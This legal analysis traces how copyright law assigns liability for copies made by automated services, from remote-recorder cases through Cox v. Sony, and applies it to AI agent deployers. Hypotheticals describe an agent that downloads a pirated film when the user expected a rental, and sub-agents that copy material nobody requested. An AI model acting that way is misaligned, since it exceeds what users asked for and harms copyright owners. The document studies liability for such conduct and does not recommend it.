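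In *Cartoon Network LP, LLLP v. CSC Holdings, Inc.* (2008), usually known as *Cablevision*, the Second Circuit disagreed with the trial court and held that a cable company did not make the copies its customers ordered from its remote recording system. The judges identified two volitional acts, one by the company, which designed, housed and maintained a system that existed only to make copies, and one by the customer, who ordered that system to copy a specific programme. With a home video recorder, the person who presses the button makes the recording, whoever manufactured or owns the machine. The judges did not think that moving the machine to the company's premises made enough difference to change that.

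The trial judge had compared Cablevision to a copy shop, which is directly liable when its staff make course packs from readings a professor supplies. The appeal judges thought this comparison overlooked the role of the employee, who receives the customer's request and then decides to operate the machine. Cablevision's customers gave their orders to a system that "automatically obeys commands and engages in no volitional conduct". That made the company more like a shop that charges people to use its photocopier.

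The analogy is weakest on the source of the content, because a shop's customers bring their own documents, while Cablevision supplied the television channels. The judges conceded that this brought the company closer to the copying. They thought it was not enough to make Cablevision the copier, because the company chose only the channels and had no say in which programmes a channel showed or when. They also left open whether a company could contribute so much to a copy that it would be directly liable even though someone else had made it.

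Cablevision did act for itself at one stage. It ran all of its programming through temporary memory whether or not anyone wanted a recording, and nobody suggested that its customers were doing this. It escaped liability for that stage only because no piece of data stayed there for more than 1.2 seconds, too short a time to count as a copy. A company that runs an AI agent could face the same problem if its system stores web pages or files before any user asks for them.

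The same appeals court applied the requirement more bluntly in *ABKCO v. Sagan* (2022). As Meyer (2025) recounts, it held that a defendant who had built an online system was not directly liable because he was not "the person who actually pressed the button". Meyer argues that this test dangerously oversimplifies the inquiry. It is less thorough than the court's 2008 analysis in *Cablevision*, where the judges considered how much the company contributed before deciding that the customer was the copier.

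### Aereo: the service performs

Aereo also kept a separate copy for each customer, but the broadcasters sued over a different right, that of performing a work publicly. According to the opinions on WIPO's website, a subscriber paid a monthly fee and picked a programme that was being broadcast. Aereo's server assigned that subscriber one of thousands of dime-sized antennas in a warehouse, saved the programme in the subscriber's own folder, and began streaming it a few seconds later. Aereo argued that it only supplied equipment and that the subscribers were performing the programmes to themselves.

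In 2014 the US Supreme Court held by six votes to three that Aereo performed the television programmes it streamed to subscribers. Justice Breyer, writing for the majority, admitted that the Copyright Act's wording alone did not show when a company performs and when it merely provides equipment, so he relied on the Act's history. In 1968 and 1974 the Court had held that early cable companies, which put antennas on hills and ran cables to people's homes, did not perform the programmes they carried. Congress rejected those decisions in 1976 by rewriting the definitions to cover cable systems and creating a licensing scheme under which they had to pay.

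Breyer thought Aereo was doing essentially what cable companies had done. He acknowledged one difference, that cable companies sent out a constant signal while Aereo's system did nothing until a subscriber clicked. But he reasoned that cable customers had also chosen what to watch, by turning a knob, and that neither viewers nor broadcasters would notice the technical difference.

Breyer's majority opinion could hold that both Aereo and its subscribers were performing, because under the 1976 definitions someone who turns on a television also performs the programme, though normally in private. A court can also find that two people made a single copy, but American courts have tended to look for only one.

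Dissenting in Aereo, Justice Scalia, joined by Justices Thomas and Alito, would have applied the volitional conduct requirement. He argued that a direct infringer must do something directed at the copyrighted work, and that whether it has done so usually depends on who selects the content. In a copy shop, the customers do. Netflix selects the films in its catalogue, so it acts even though its system responds automatically when someone presses play. He compared Aereo to "a copy shop that provides its patrons with a library card" because its subscribers chose from whatever was on the air.

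Scalia shared the majority's feeling that the law ought not to allow Aereo's business, and pointed out that the broadcasters still had claims for secondary liability and for copying. But he objected that resemblance to cable television was no test at all. If live television was the decisive feature, Aereo could avoid the ruling by making subscribers wait until a programme had finished.

Breyer partly answered this by limiting the decision. He said that a user's involvement and choice of content might well matter for other kinds of service, and he declined to rule on cloud storage or remote recorders like Cablevision's. He also never said whether Aereo met the volition requirement. A lawyer who had filed a brief in the case noted on the technology-policy blog Project DISCO that the majority did not specifically call Aereo the volitional actor. *Aereo* therefore shows that a service can be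 the actor even when it responds only to a user's command, but it is weak authority for products that do not resemble cable television.

### RecordTV and Optus: similar statutes, opposite answers

Singapore and Australia are particularly useful to compare because their copyright statutes were so alike. Both gave the owner of a broadcast the exclusive right "to make a cinematograph film of the broadcast". Both made it an infringement to do this or to authorise someone else to do it, and both let people record broadcasts for private and domestic use.

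#### Singapore: the user made the copy

RecordTV launched a free online recorder in July 2007. Users chose from a list of the coming week's programmes on channels owned by MediaCorp, Singapore's state-owned broadcaster. RecordTV's tuners and computers recorded each chosen programme, and the users who had requested it could stream it for up to 15 days. When MediaCorp demanded that the service stop, RecordTV sued it for making groundless legal threats, and MediaCorp counterclaimed for copyright infringement.

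In *RecordTV Pte Ltd v MediaCorp TV Singapore Pte Ltd and others* (2010), the Singapore Court of Appeal held that the users had made the copies. Its first reason was that the service did the same job as a home video recorder, so it did not matter that RecordTV kept the machine and could switch it off. Its second was that the service was more convenient than a home recorder. The second reason explains why the court wanted RecordTV to win, but hardly shows that the users did the copying.

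The judges also did not address a problem with how the system stored programmes. At first it kept only one recording of each programme, however many people had requested it. If a hundred users ask for the same film and the company makes one copy, it is hard to say which user made it.

The trial judge had also treated the users as the copiers, but he rejected the American distinction between asking an employee and commanding a machine. He found RecordTV liable on other grounds, including that it had communicated the programmes to the public. Singapore's Copyright Act attributed a communication to the person "responsible for determining the content of the communication". He thought the user controlled only the choice of programme, and the company's process governed everything after that. He reasoned that if a fault turned the recording into static, nobody could say the user had determined that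 content.

The Singapore Court of Appeal thought the example too extreme to help. When the system worked as intended, the user's choice determined the content through to playback. If a fault sent static instead, neither the user nor RecordTV had intended it. The court added that each user received the recordings privately, so there had been no communication to the public in any case.

The remaining claim was that RecordTV had authorised its users' copying. The court considered the company's control over the means of infringement, its relationship with the users, the precautions it took, and what it knew. These factors favoured RecordTV mainly because its terms allowed people to record only what they could lawfully record at home, as holders of Singapore television licences could. RecordTV won damages for the threats and an injunction against further threats.

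#### Australia: the company made the copy, perhaps with the subscriber

In mid-2011, the Australian telecommunications company Optus introduced TV Now, a service that recorded programmes from 15 free television channels in each of five cities. Subscribers opened a programme guide on a phone or computer and clicked "record". Optus's system checked a database for requests once a minute and made four recordings of each requested programme, one for each kind of device the subscriber might use. Optus kept the recordings in Sydney for up to 30 days. The basic plan was free, and about $10 a month bought 20 hours of recording.

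Australia's two main football leagues objected, and so did Telstra, a rival that had bought the exclusive right to show free-to-air broadcasts of the leagues' matches online and on mobile phones. The trial judge followed *Cablevision* and *RecordTV* and held that the subscriber had made the recordings.

On appeal, in the Federal Court of Australia's *National Rugby League Investments Pty Limited v Singtel Optus Pty Ltd* (2012), three judges said they found the question difficult and considered four answers:

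1. Optus made the copies as the subscriber's agent.
2. The subscriber made them, using a facility that Optus provided.
3. Optus made them, using its own technology to perform its contract.
4. Optus and the subscriber made them jointly.

The judges quickly rejected the idea that Optus was acting as its users' agent, because nothing in the terms of service suggested it. They added that agency would not have protected Optus from liability, since an agent who makes a copy has still made it and is liable together with the principal. A deployer could therefore gain little in a case like this by arguing that it was only acting as its user's legal agent.

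The judges then ruled out the subscriber as the sole maker. The Act defined films and recordings as images or sounds embodied in a physical thing, so the judges read "make" as producing such a thing. A subscriber could start the process with a click without being solely responsible for the result. Optus had designed the system and kept possession of the recordings, and most subscribers probably did not know that there were four recordings. The judges borrowed the expression "main performer" from a translation of *Rokuraku II* to describe Optus.

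The judges in the Optus case also distrusted the video-recorder analogy because it distracted from what Optus had designed its system to do. They noted that the American scholar Jane Ginsburg had questioned both the analogy and the wider reasoning in *Cablevision*, and that American trial courts were divided about automated services.

The judges did not choose between the last two answers, because Optus lost either way. If Optus and the subscriber had acted together under a common design, each was liable for the whole. The private-use defence covered a person who makes a recording "solely for private and domestic use", and the court held that Optus could not rely on it even as a joint maker. The judges emphasized that when the government proposed the defence in 2006, it had in mind individuals recording at home on their own devices. Parliament later dropped the reference to the home, but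 the court did not read this as extending the defence to Optus.

### VCAST: copying for someone else

VCAST, a British company, offered recordings of Italian television. According to SCL's *Copyright and Copies in the Cloud*, the customer selected a programme and a time slot, and VCAST picked up the signal with its own antennas and saved the recording in cloud storage that the customer had specified. VCAST asked a court in Turin to declare the service lawful under the exception for private copying, and the court referred the matter to the EU Court of Justice.

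The EU court accepted part of VCAST's argument. According to LK Shields' *EU court defines boundaries for cloud based services recorded TV programmes*, the court confirmed that people can benefit from the private copying exception without making the copy themselves. Who makes the copy therefore matters much less than it did in Japan or Australia, because a customer can have a company do the recording and, in principle, still have a lawful private copy.

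In *VCAST v RTI* (2017), VCAST lost because it delivered the programmes to its customers as well as recording them, and the CJEU treated the delivery as a new transmission. According to Weblaw's summary, VCAST needed the rightholders' consent because it and the broadcaster used different technical means and each transmitted to its own public. The keywords at the head of the judgment include the provider's "active involvement" in the recording, but the court did not need to decide whether this made VCAST the copier.

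According to Wolters Kluwer's *Up in the Cloud*, Advocate General Szpunar, who advised the court, proposed that the exception should generally cover cloud copying, though not VCAST's service. The court dealt only with services like VCAST's, so a company that copies files its customers already have the right to use could be in a much better position.

The five television cases compare as follows:

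| Case | Act in dispute | Who did it | Main reason | Did the operator win? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Cablevision*, Second Circuit, 2008 | Copying | Customer | The system only obeyed the customer's command | Yes |
| *RecordTV*, Singapore Court of Appeal, 2010 | Copying and communication | User | The service did the job of a home recorder, and the user chose the programme | Yes |
| *Optus*, Federal Court of Australia, 2012 | Copying | Optus, alone or with the subscriber | To "make" a copy is to produce a physical thing | No |
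| *Aereo*, US Supreme Court, 2014 | Public performance | Aereo as well as its subscribers | Aereo closely resembled a cable company | No |
| *VCAST*, CJEU, 2017 | Communication to the public | VCAST | It retransmitted broadcasts to a new public | No |

### What explains the different answers

Some of the disagreement arises because the cases concern different acts. The judges in *Cablevision* warned that a customer who copies a programme does not necessarily perform it, because the American statute defines "perform" but not the verb "copy". A company can transmit a recording that its customer made, so *Aereo* and *VCAST* are compatible with the view that users of a remote recorder make the copies.

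However, the wording of the statutes does not explain why the Singapore and Australian courts disagreed, because both were interpreting the word "make" in almost identical provisions. The Australian judges relied on the definitions of films and copies, but a home video recorder also embodies a programme in a physical thing, and nobody thinks its manufacturer makes the recording. The definitions describe what has to be produced, so they do not settle which of two people produced it.

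Secondary liability explains more about the contrast between Japan and the United States. The Second Circuit said it could define direct liability narrowly because contributory liability "stands ready" to protect copyright owners. How much protection it provides now depends on the Supreme Court's decision in *Cox v. Sony*. Japan's Copyright Act had no general civil provision for secondary liability, so Japanese courts had a stronger reason to call the operator the copier. But Singapore and Australia reached opposite results even though both had liability for authorising infringement. That liability was also of little use to MediaCorp in *RecordTV*, because what the users did was mostly lawful.

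Private-copying exceptions largely determine how much depends on who made the copy, though they don't help a court decide who did. Optus needed its subscribers to be the makers, because only they could claim to be recording for their own use. The EU court could leave the question open because the EU exception also covers copies that someone else makes for the user. In the United States, the Supreme Court had treated most home recording for later viewing as fair use since 1984, but Cablevision had given up that defence, so its case depended entirely on not being the copier.

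The results also fit a pattern that the courts did not adopt as a test. Operators won when the judges saw little harm to an existing market, and lost when the service competed with something other companies paid to provide. Cablevision already had licences for the channels it carried. In Singapore, the judges thought MediaCorp had lost nothing, because licensed viewers could already watch and record its programmes without paying it a subscription. Optus, by contrast, gave its customers access to matches for which Telstra had bought exclusive online rights, and described the product as "disruptive" in its own board papers. Aereo sold a service for which cable companies needed licences, and VCAST retransmitted programmes without anyone's consent.

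Five cases cannot prove that this was the real reason, and the Australian judges presented their decision as statutory interpretation. But the cases do suggest that courts outside Japan also do what Justice Kanetsuki said courts must do in *Rokuraku II*, which is to consider the social and economic side of copying. An AI company that relies on the video-recorder analogy should expect judges to ask what its agent replaces as well as who pressed the button.

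### Volition and software that chooses its own steps

The reasoning in *Cablevision* depends on the factual assumption that the machine simply obeys. The recorder did, copying only the programme the customer had selected. AI agents sometimes do the same. If a user asks an agent to record a named show at a stated time, the user has chosen the work and ordered the copy, and an American court could apply *Cablevision* with little difficulty.

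Suppose instead that the user asks for "something the children can watch on the flight". The agent searches the web, chooses a film, finds an unlicensed copy and downloads it. The user wanted a film but did not choose this one, and might have expected the agent to rent it. The deployer and the developer did not know about the request. Justice Scalia asked who selected the content, and here it is not obvious that any person did. The deployer is not quite like Netflix either, because it did not assemble a catalogue in advance.

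If nobody supplied the volition, nobody is a direct infringer. Contributory liability then fails too, because it requires someone else to have infringed directly, as Judge Whyte noted in *Netcom*. Judges are unlikely to accept a result in which the copyright owner can identify an infringing copy but has no one to sue for making it.

In *Minds, Machines, and the Law*, Chatterjee and Fromer (2019) distinguish a mental state's conscious properties (roughly, what it is like to experience) from its functional ones (roughly, what it does). Using volition in copyright as their example, they argue that some legal requirements about mental states may concern only the functional properties, which machines can have. On this view, an agent that selects a film and takes steps to copy it might meet the volition requirement even though it experiences nothing.

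This answers the objection that software cannot have volition, but software cannot be a defendant, so a court would still need one. The comparison with a copy-shop employee suggests the deployer, the company that provides the agent. If the agent does what an employee does when filling a customer's vague order, the deployer looks more like a shop that makes course packs than the owner of a photocopier. The deployer could reply that the agent was working for the user. Comparing machines with employees does not settle who made the copy, because the trial judge in *RecordTV* saw no difference between them and still held that the user made it.

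A court could also take the word "causation" in *Netcom* seriously. The judges in *Cablevision* quoted a leading torts textbook's test of whose conduct was a significant enough cause to justify legal responsibility, and they allowed that more than one actor might meet it. A court can apply this test to an AI agent without deciding whether software has a will. A user who names a film and a pirate site has contributed a great deal. If the instruction is vague, the user has contributed less, and the deployer's decisions about which sites the agent may use and when it must ask for approval matter more.

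The button test from *ABKCO v. Sagan* fits agents badly. The only button a person presses may be the one that sends the instruction, before anyone knows that the agent will copy anything. If that press is the decisive act, the user is the copier almost every time, even when the agent could have used an easy, lawful alternative. If the test instead requires someone to press a button for the particular copy, there may be no such person.

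The Australian court's idea of joint makers fits shared control better, but it requires a common design. Optus's subscribers chose the match and wanted it recorded, whereas a user who expected the agent to rent the film shares no plan to make an unlawful copy. The court's other answer was that the maker is whoever produces the physical copy with its own technology. That would then point to the deployer if the agent saves the film on the deployer's servers, but towards the user if the software runs on the user's laptop, even though the agent made the same choices in both cases.

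Singapore's approach is least helpful when the agent misunderstands the instruction. The Court of Appeal accepted that a user does not determine the content of a faulty recording, but it did not want to attribute the fault to the company's intention either. It could leave the question open because a recording of static infringes nobody's copyright, but an agent that misreads a request may download an entire film, which could infringe.

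## When is one party liable for what another did?

A company may be liable for an unlawful copy that someone else made. The Second Circuit decided that Cablevision's customers had made their own recordings, but it pointed out that copyright owners could still sue companies for contributory liability. That claim has been much harder to win since the US Supreme Court decided *Cox v. Sony* in March 2026.

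Secondary liability rests either on a relationship or on fault. An employer answers for an employee because of their relationship, even if the employer was blameless. Someone who knowingly helps a fraudster answers for the choice to help. The main routes in American law would apply to the deployer of an AI agent roughly like this:

| Route | What the claimant must show | Leading authority | Applied to a deployer |
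|---|---|---|---|
| Employer's liability | An employee committed a wrong in the course of the job | Long-standing common law | It answers for its engineers, but the software is not an employee |
| Vicarious liability in copyright | The defendant could supervise the infringer and profited directly from the infringement | *Shapiro, Bernstein v. H. L. Green* (1963) | It can halt the agent, but a flat subscription may not count as direct profit |
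| Contributory liability in copyright | The defendant intended the infringement | *Cox v. Sony* (2026) | It is fairly safe if the agent has many lawful uses and it does not promote unlawful ones |
| Aiding and abetting | The defendant consciously took part in another's wrong to help it succeed | *Twitter v. Taamneh* (2023) | Offering the agent to everyone is not enough, but knowingly helping one fraudster may be |

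### Employers and contractors

An employer is liable for wrongs that its employees commit in the course of their jobs, however carefully it chose and trained them. If a courier firm's driver carelessly injures a cyclist during a delivery, the firm must pay even if its managers did nothing wrong. The driver is liable too, but the firm is more likely to have money and insurance.

Someone who hires an independent contractor is generally not liable for harm the contractor causes. If a householder hires a plumber who floods the flat below, the neighbour has a claim against the plumber but usually not against the householder. Courts make exceptions, for example when the work is unusually dangerous or the householder carelessly picked someone incompetent.

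The driver and the plumber differ in how much control the hiring party has over the manner of the work. The Restatement (Third) of Agency defines an employee as an agent whose principal has the right to control the "manner and means" of the work. The courier firm chooses the van, the route and the delivery times, so it can make accidents less likely. The householder asks for a working tap and leaves the method to the plumber, who runs a separate business and can insure it.

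A user who asks an AI agent for tickets has about as much control over it as the householder has over the courier. The deployer's control is closer to the courier firm's, because it decides which tools the agent has and when it must stop. But the deployer cannot be vicariously liable for the software as the firm is for the driver, because software is not a person and cannot commit a wrong. Some scholars would apply the contractor rules to AI agents by analogy, but for now the rules govern only the people and companies around the agent. The deployer is liable if its engineer carelessly removes a safeguard. If the deployer is an independent business carrying out tasks for the user, the user is not ordinarily liable for the deployer's carelessness.

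### Control and profit in copyright

In copyright cases, American courts have extended the employer's rule well beyond employment. The Second Circuit held in 1963 that a defendant can be vicariously liable for an infringer who is not its employee (Ochoa, 2026, *U.S. Supreme Court Narrows Secondary Liability in Copyright Law*). The defendant must have the right and ability to supervise the infringing activity and a direct financial interest in it, but need not know about the infringement.

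Judges developed this rule by comparing two kinds of business, which CALI's *Indirect Infringement* calls the "landlord-tenant" and "dance hall" models. A landlord who collects a fixed rent and does not supervise the tenant is not liable for the tenant's infringement. A dance hall operator is liable for infringing music its band plays, because it runs the hall and the music attracts paying customers. In *Fonovisa v. Cherry Auction* (1996), the Ninth Circuit applied the dance hall model to a flea market where vendors sold counterfeit recordings, because the operator could expel vendors and earned money from shoppers who came for the cheap recordings.

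Someone who hires an independent contractor is usually not liable for what the contractor does. Many bands are independent contractors, so this rule would have protected many dance halls when bands infringed copyright. According to Ochoa, a committee of the House of Representatives considered an exemption of that kind in 1976 and rejected it. The committee explained that a proprietor was liable for an infringing performance if it expected to gain commercially and either supervised the venue or controlled the programme.

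These requirements closely resemble the management and profit that Japanese courts looked for under the karaoke rule. The Congressional Research Service's *Supreme Court Limits Secondary Copyright Liability for Internet Service Providers* (2026) uses the owner of an entertainment venue as its example of vicarious liability. But an American court that holds a venue vicariously liable still regards the musician as the infringer, whereas the Japanese Supreme Court treated the bar in *Club Cat's Eye* as the performer. The customers had infringed nothing, because they sang without payment. A vicarious liability claim would therefore have failed, however much control and profit the bar had.

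American courts can also be stricter about profit. In the *Cox* litigation, record companies sued an Internet provider whose subscribers shared music unlawfully. According to Ochoa, the Fourth Circuit rejected the vicarious liability claim because subscribers paid a flat monthly fee whatever they did online, so Cox would have earned the same if they had all stopped infringing. The record companies pointed out that file sharing made up 13% of Cox's traffic, and that subscribers with 20 or more infringement notices paid more because they used more data. The judges replied that people also buy fast connections for lawful films and games, and that nothing showed that the chance to infringe had attracted customers. By contrast, the Japanese appeal court in *File Rogue* found sufficient profit in a free service.

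For AI agents, profit is likely to be harder to prove than control. Ochoa notes that most courts accept the power to cut off a customer as sufficient control, and a deployer can usually do much more. A deployer that charges a flat subscription could rely on the Fourth Circuit's reasoning. One that takes a commission on each completed task would have a weaker argument, since it would earn money from the infringing tasks. The Supreme Court declined the record companies' request to review the profit requirement, so the law of vicarious liability remains as the lower courts left it.

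### Contributory liability before Cox

Contributory liability depends on the defendant's own conduct and state of mind. The Supreme Court first found it in *Kalem v. Harper Brothers* (1911). Kalem had filmed scenes from the novel *Ben-Hur* and sold the film to dealers, and theatres infringed the copyright by showing it. Kalem argued that it had only sold films, but the Court held it liable because it had "not only expected but invoked by advertisement" the infringing use. The Court also suggested that a seller who merely knows or suspects what a buyer intends might not be liable.

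The question arose again when Universal and Disney sued Sony because people were using its Betamax home video recorder to record their programmes. In *Sony v. Universal* (1984), the Supreme Court held by five votes to four that selling copying equipment is not contributory infringement if the equipment is capable of substantial noninfringing uses. The majority found two such uses. The first was recording programmes whose owners were happy to allow it, including the major sports leagues and the children's presenter Fred Rogers. The second was recording other programmes to watch later, which the majority held was fair use. Ochoa recounts that the justices had first voted the other way, until Justice O'Connor changed her mind.

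*MGM v. Grokster* (2005) concerned software that let people exchange files directly, mostly music and films they had no right to share. An earlier service, Napster, had kept a central index of the files and lost in court. Grokster and a similar company, StreamCast, avoided keeping such an index, so they had no control over the software once people had downloaded it. The Ninth Circuit thought *Sony* protected them because the software also had lawful uses.

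The Supreme Court disagreed. It explained that *Sony* only prevents courts from presuming bad intent from a product's design or from the seller's knowledge of how people use it. A company that distributes a product in order to promote infringement is liable if its statements or other active steps show that purpose. The justices relied on evidence that the companies had courted former Napster users, had not tried to filter out infringing files, and earned more from advertising the more people used the software. They added that the lack of filters alone would not have been enough.

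Lower courts meanwhile applied a broader test, which the Second Circuit had set out in 1971. A defendant was liable if it knew about the infringement and caused, induced or materially contributed to it. Under this test, an online service often had to act once a copyright owner reported a particular infringement.

### What Cox v. Sony requires

Cox supplied Internet access to about six million subscribers. According to the opinions published by FindLaw, a company working for Sony and other record companies sent Cox 163,148 notices over about two years, each identifying a connection that someone had used to share music unlawfully. Cox sent warnings, then suspended service, and could terminate a subscriber after 13 notices. In that period it terminated only 32 subscribers for infringement, but hundreds of thousands for not paying their bills. Cox said its warnings and suspensions had ended 98%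 of the infringement identified.

A jury awarded the record companies $1 billion. The Fourth Circuit upheld the finding of contributory liability, because Cox had kept supplying people it knew to be infringing. On 25 March 2026 the Supreme Court unanimously reversed that decision. Justice Thomas, writing for seven justices, held that the provider of a service is contributorily liable only if it intended people to use the service to infringe. A copyright owner can prove this in only two ways:

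1. **Inducement:** the provider actively encouraged infringement through specific acts, such as marketing the service as a way to infringe.
2. **Tailoring:** the service has no substantial or commercially significant use except infringement.

A company is not liable merely for knowing that its customers infringe copyright, or for failing to stop them. Cox had made weak efforts to discourage infringement, and an Internet connection has many lawful uses.

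Justice Sotomayor, joined by Justice Jackson, agreed that Cox should win but objected to limiting the proof of intent to these two methods. She also thought the majority had made the Digital Millennium Copyright Act of 1998 largely pointless. The Act protects Internet providers from some copyright claims if they have a reasonable policy of terminating repeat infringers, but a provider that faces no liability for serving repeat infringers has little reason to adopt such a policy. Thomas answered that the Act creates defences and does not make anyone liable.

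Ochoa criticises the majority for ignoring the difference between a product and a service. Sony had no further dealings with a buyer after selling a video recorder, whereas a service provider has a continuing relationship with its customers and can learn that a particular one is infringing. The criticism applies even more strongly to AI agents. Thomas emphasised that an Internet provider cannot tell which person in a household is using a connection and cannot directly control what they do with it, but the deployer of an agent may have a log of every instruction and step, and may be running the browser itself.

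A copyright owner could use this difference to argue that *Cox* should not protect deployers, but Thomas stated the rule for service providers generally, with no exception for those that know more. In the example of the agent that downloads an unlicensed film for the children's flight, a deployer that sells a general-purpose agent and has never encouraged piracy should defeat a contributory claim, even if it has seen many similar downloads in its logs. The copyright owner would do better to argue that the deployer made the copy itself, since direct infringement requires no intent.

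The safe harbours in the 1998 Act may not protect the deployer against such a claim. As Ochoa explains, they cover carrying data, storing it temporarily, hosting users' material, and providing search tools or links. An agent that chooses a film and downloads it does not fit easily into any of these categories. Websites that host videos, however, have good reason to remove infringing ones on request, because this can protect them from direct and vicarious liability too.

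### The first rulings after Cox

The Congressional Research Service expects *Cox* to make claims against AI companies harder to win when it is users who infringe. Some claimants evidently agree. *Cox Communications decision continues to wipe out contributory infringement claims in lawsuits* (ChatGPT Is Eating the World, 2026) reported in July that another group of publishers had dropped its contributory claim against an AI company, and predicted that most of the remaining claims would be dropped too. Mann, in *Justices reject billion-dollar judgment for copyright infringement by internet service provider*, expects defendants to cite the decision in disputes about AI that misbehaves in ways no one designed it to.

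Other claims have survived, though only at the stage where judges assume the claimant's allegations are true. Frankfurt Kurnit's *How Courts Are Starting to Apply Cox* (2026) describes a lawsuit by writers against the chipmaker NVIDIA. NVIDIA offered customers a toolkit for building language models, which allegedly included scripts for downloading a dataset that contained pirated books. NVIDIA compared the toolkit to Cox's Internet service. In May 2026 the judge let the claim proceed because it concerned the scripts, which plausibly had no lawful use.

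This matters for AI agents because people extend them with small add-ons. A general-purpose agent has many lawful uses, but an add-on that only copies films from a protected streaming site may have none. If courts consider each add-on separately, its supplier could be liable even though the agent as a whole would pass the test.

Judges have disagreed about whether ignoring complaints can make a company liable for its users' infringement. Frankfurt Kurnit describes a photographer who said Twitter did nothing after he sent it more than 100 notices about his pictures. The court allowed his claims to continue and distinguished Cox, which had at least tried to discourage infringement. That ruling is hard to reconcile with Thomas's statement that inaction does not prove intent. *eBay Defeats Contributory Copyright Claim*, on Eric Goldman's blog, summarises a later case against eBay in which the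 court held that knowingly leaving infringing listings online was not inducement.

Advertising can be better evidence of intent. Film studios have sued the Chinese company MiniMax over Hailuo AI, a program that generates images and video of their characters. According to Loeb & Loeb's *Disney Enterprises Inc v MiniMax* (2026), the studios alleged that the company advertised the program with generated images of those characters and carried on after the studios complained. Bloomberg Government's *Disney's Copyright Suit Against Chinese AI Developer Advances* (2026) reported in May that a federal judge allowed both the direct and secondary claims to proceed.

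Trademark law still has a broader rule than the one *Cox* set for copyright. Under a 1982 Supreme Court decision, a supplier is liable if it keeps supplying someone who it "knows or has reason to know" is infringing a trademark. Ochoa predicts that defendants will use *Cox* to challenge this rule. Unless they succeed, a deployer is at greater risk if it keeps serving a user whose agent sells counterfeit handbags than if it keeps serving a user who copies films.

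### Aiding and abetting

Outside copyright, a claimant can often sue a helper for aiding and abetting. In *Twitter v. Taamneh* (2023), relatives of a man killed in an Islamic State attack on an Istanbul nightclub sued Twitter, Facebook and Google, alleging that the companies had aided the group by letting it use their platforms. The Supreme Court unanimously rejected the claim. As Sotomayor explained in *Cox*, an aider must consciously and culpably take part in the wrongful act to help it succeed.

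The Court applied the same idea in 2025, when it rejected Mexico's lawsuit against American gun manufacturers over weapons that had reached criminals. The manufacturers sold to middlemen, who supplied both honest and dishonest dealers. Mexico had not alleged that the manufacturers treated the dishonest ones any differently.

Knowledge can nevertheless establish liability more easily under aiding and abetting than under the majority's test in *Cox*. Under the common law, a court can treat people as intending a result if they know it is substantially certain to follow from their actions. In Sotomayor's example, someone who hands over a gun knowing that the recipient will shoot somebody may be liable even without wanting anyone to be shot.

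She would have applied this approach to Cox, and the company would still have won because it did not know who was infringing. A notice identified only an internet connection, which a family, a neighbour with the Wi-Fi password or a whole university might be using. An AI company may know much more. If its staff have read a user's instructions to collect money for a fake charity and they leave the agent running, they know who is committing the fraud and how the agent is helping. The company is then in a much worse position than Twitter, which offered the Islamic State the same service as everyone else. If nobody at the company has looked at the logs, the claimant will find it much harder to prove intent.

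### Winny: the acquittal of a toolmaker

Japanese courts have been more cautious about holding people liable for making tools than for running facilities. The best-known example involves Winny, a file-sharing program that Isamu Kaneko first released on his website in May 2002. It let users exchange files directly and made the senders hard to trace. According to the Supreme Court of Japan's *Case charged for accessoryship to violation of the Copyright Act* (2011), one user made 25 video games available through Winny without permission, and another did the same with two films. Prosecutors charged both users with copyright offences and Kaneko with aiding them.

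The Kyoto District Court convicted Kaneko in December 2006 and fined him ¥1.5 million, according to Sato's *Winny Trial "Copyright Infringement Aid Case"*. The Osaka High Court acquitted him in 2009. It held that someone who supplies software with both lawful and unlawful uses is an accessory only if they recommend using it exclusively or mainly for unlawful purposes.

The Supreme Court upheld the acquittal on 19 December 2011, but it thought the High Court's test was too narrow. It wanted to avoid discouraging people from developing software, and held that a general possibility of misuse was not enough for a conviction. It described two situations in which the supplier of such a program would be an accessory:

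1. The supplier knows of and accepts a specific, immediate risk that someone will use the program to infringe copyright, and that person does so.
2. Infringing users are very likely to be too numerous to dismiss as exceptions. The supplier knows and accepts this, and someone then infringes.

The majority found that Winny created the second kind of risk. About 40% of the files on its network seemed to be copyrighted works that users were exchanging without permission, and anyone could download the program for free. However, the prosecution had not proved that Kaneko knew the misuse was so widespread. He knew that some people were infringing and that their number was growing, and he had downloaded many apparently copyrighted files himself. But he was mainly interested in whether the technology worked, and he had repeatedly told users not to exchange illegal files.

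Justice Takehiko Otani dissented because he thought Kaneko must have understood how people were using the program. Kaneko had read magazine articles about it, and he had designed the features that made infringement easy. Unlike the majority, Otani took the warnings as evidence that Kaneko saw the danger, and Kaneko then continued to distribute Winny without doing anything to limit misuse.

People used both File Rogue and Winny to share files directly with each other. The company behind File Rogue counted as the actor because it ran a central server and managed the exchange. Winny had no central server, so Kaneko was at most an accessory, and the prosecution had to prove what he knew and accepted.

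The contrast is partly because *File Rogue* was a civil claim and Winny was a prosecution, so Kaneko's acquittal does not show that he would have defeated a claim for damages. But the karaoke rule would have been difficult to apply to him, because he gave the program away and did not manage the exchanges. A developer that publishes a model for anyone to download is in a similar position, while a deployer that runs agents on its own servers is closer to File Rogue's operator.

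A deployer is also less likely to succeed with Kaneko's defence. Nobody had accurate figures on how Winny was being used when he released it, whereas a company that runs agents can often measure what they do. If its own figures showed that 40% of tasks involved infringement, warnings in the terms of service would help it little under the second part of the Japanese test. In the United States, the same company might still escape contributory liability under *Cox*, provided it had not encouraged infringement and the remaining tasks were lawful.

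### When there is no primary wrongdoer

Secondary liability normally requires someone else to have committed a wrong. In copyright, this applies to both vicarious and contributory liability (Duke Law, 2014). When an AI agent is involved, it may be hard to find the person who committed the wrong.

In *Operational Agency*, Mukherjee and Chang (2026) describe a user who asks an agent for a report on market trends. The agent launches several smaller agents, which copy large amounts of copyrighted material. None of the software can be a defendant. The user's instruction was general and apparently lawful, and it may be too remote from the copying to make the user the copier. Secondary liability fails as well, because the user didn't know about the copying and couldn't supervise it. A developer can argue that its system has substantial lawful uses. Mukherjee and Chang call the result an "accountability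 chasm".

The example is realistic, and the difficulty in it is whether the user's instruction caused the copying closely enough to make the user a direct infringer. The user's innocence doesn't affect this, because direct infringement requires no intent. If a court decides that the user caused the copying, the claimant can try to hold the deployer secondarily liable. If it decides that the deployer did, the deployer is the direct infringer and the claimant doesn't need secondary liability. Someone is liable unless the court finds that neither the user nor the deployer caused the copying.

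The same is true of other wrongs that do not depend on a guilty mind. Someone who walks across a neighbour's field, honestly believing they are on a public path, is still trespassing. Someone who buys a stolen bicycle and resells it is liable to the owner, even if they had no reason to suspect it was stolen. When an agent does something similar, a court may have to decide whose act it was, but it does not have to find that anyone meant harm.

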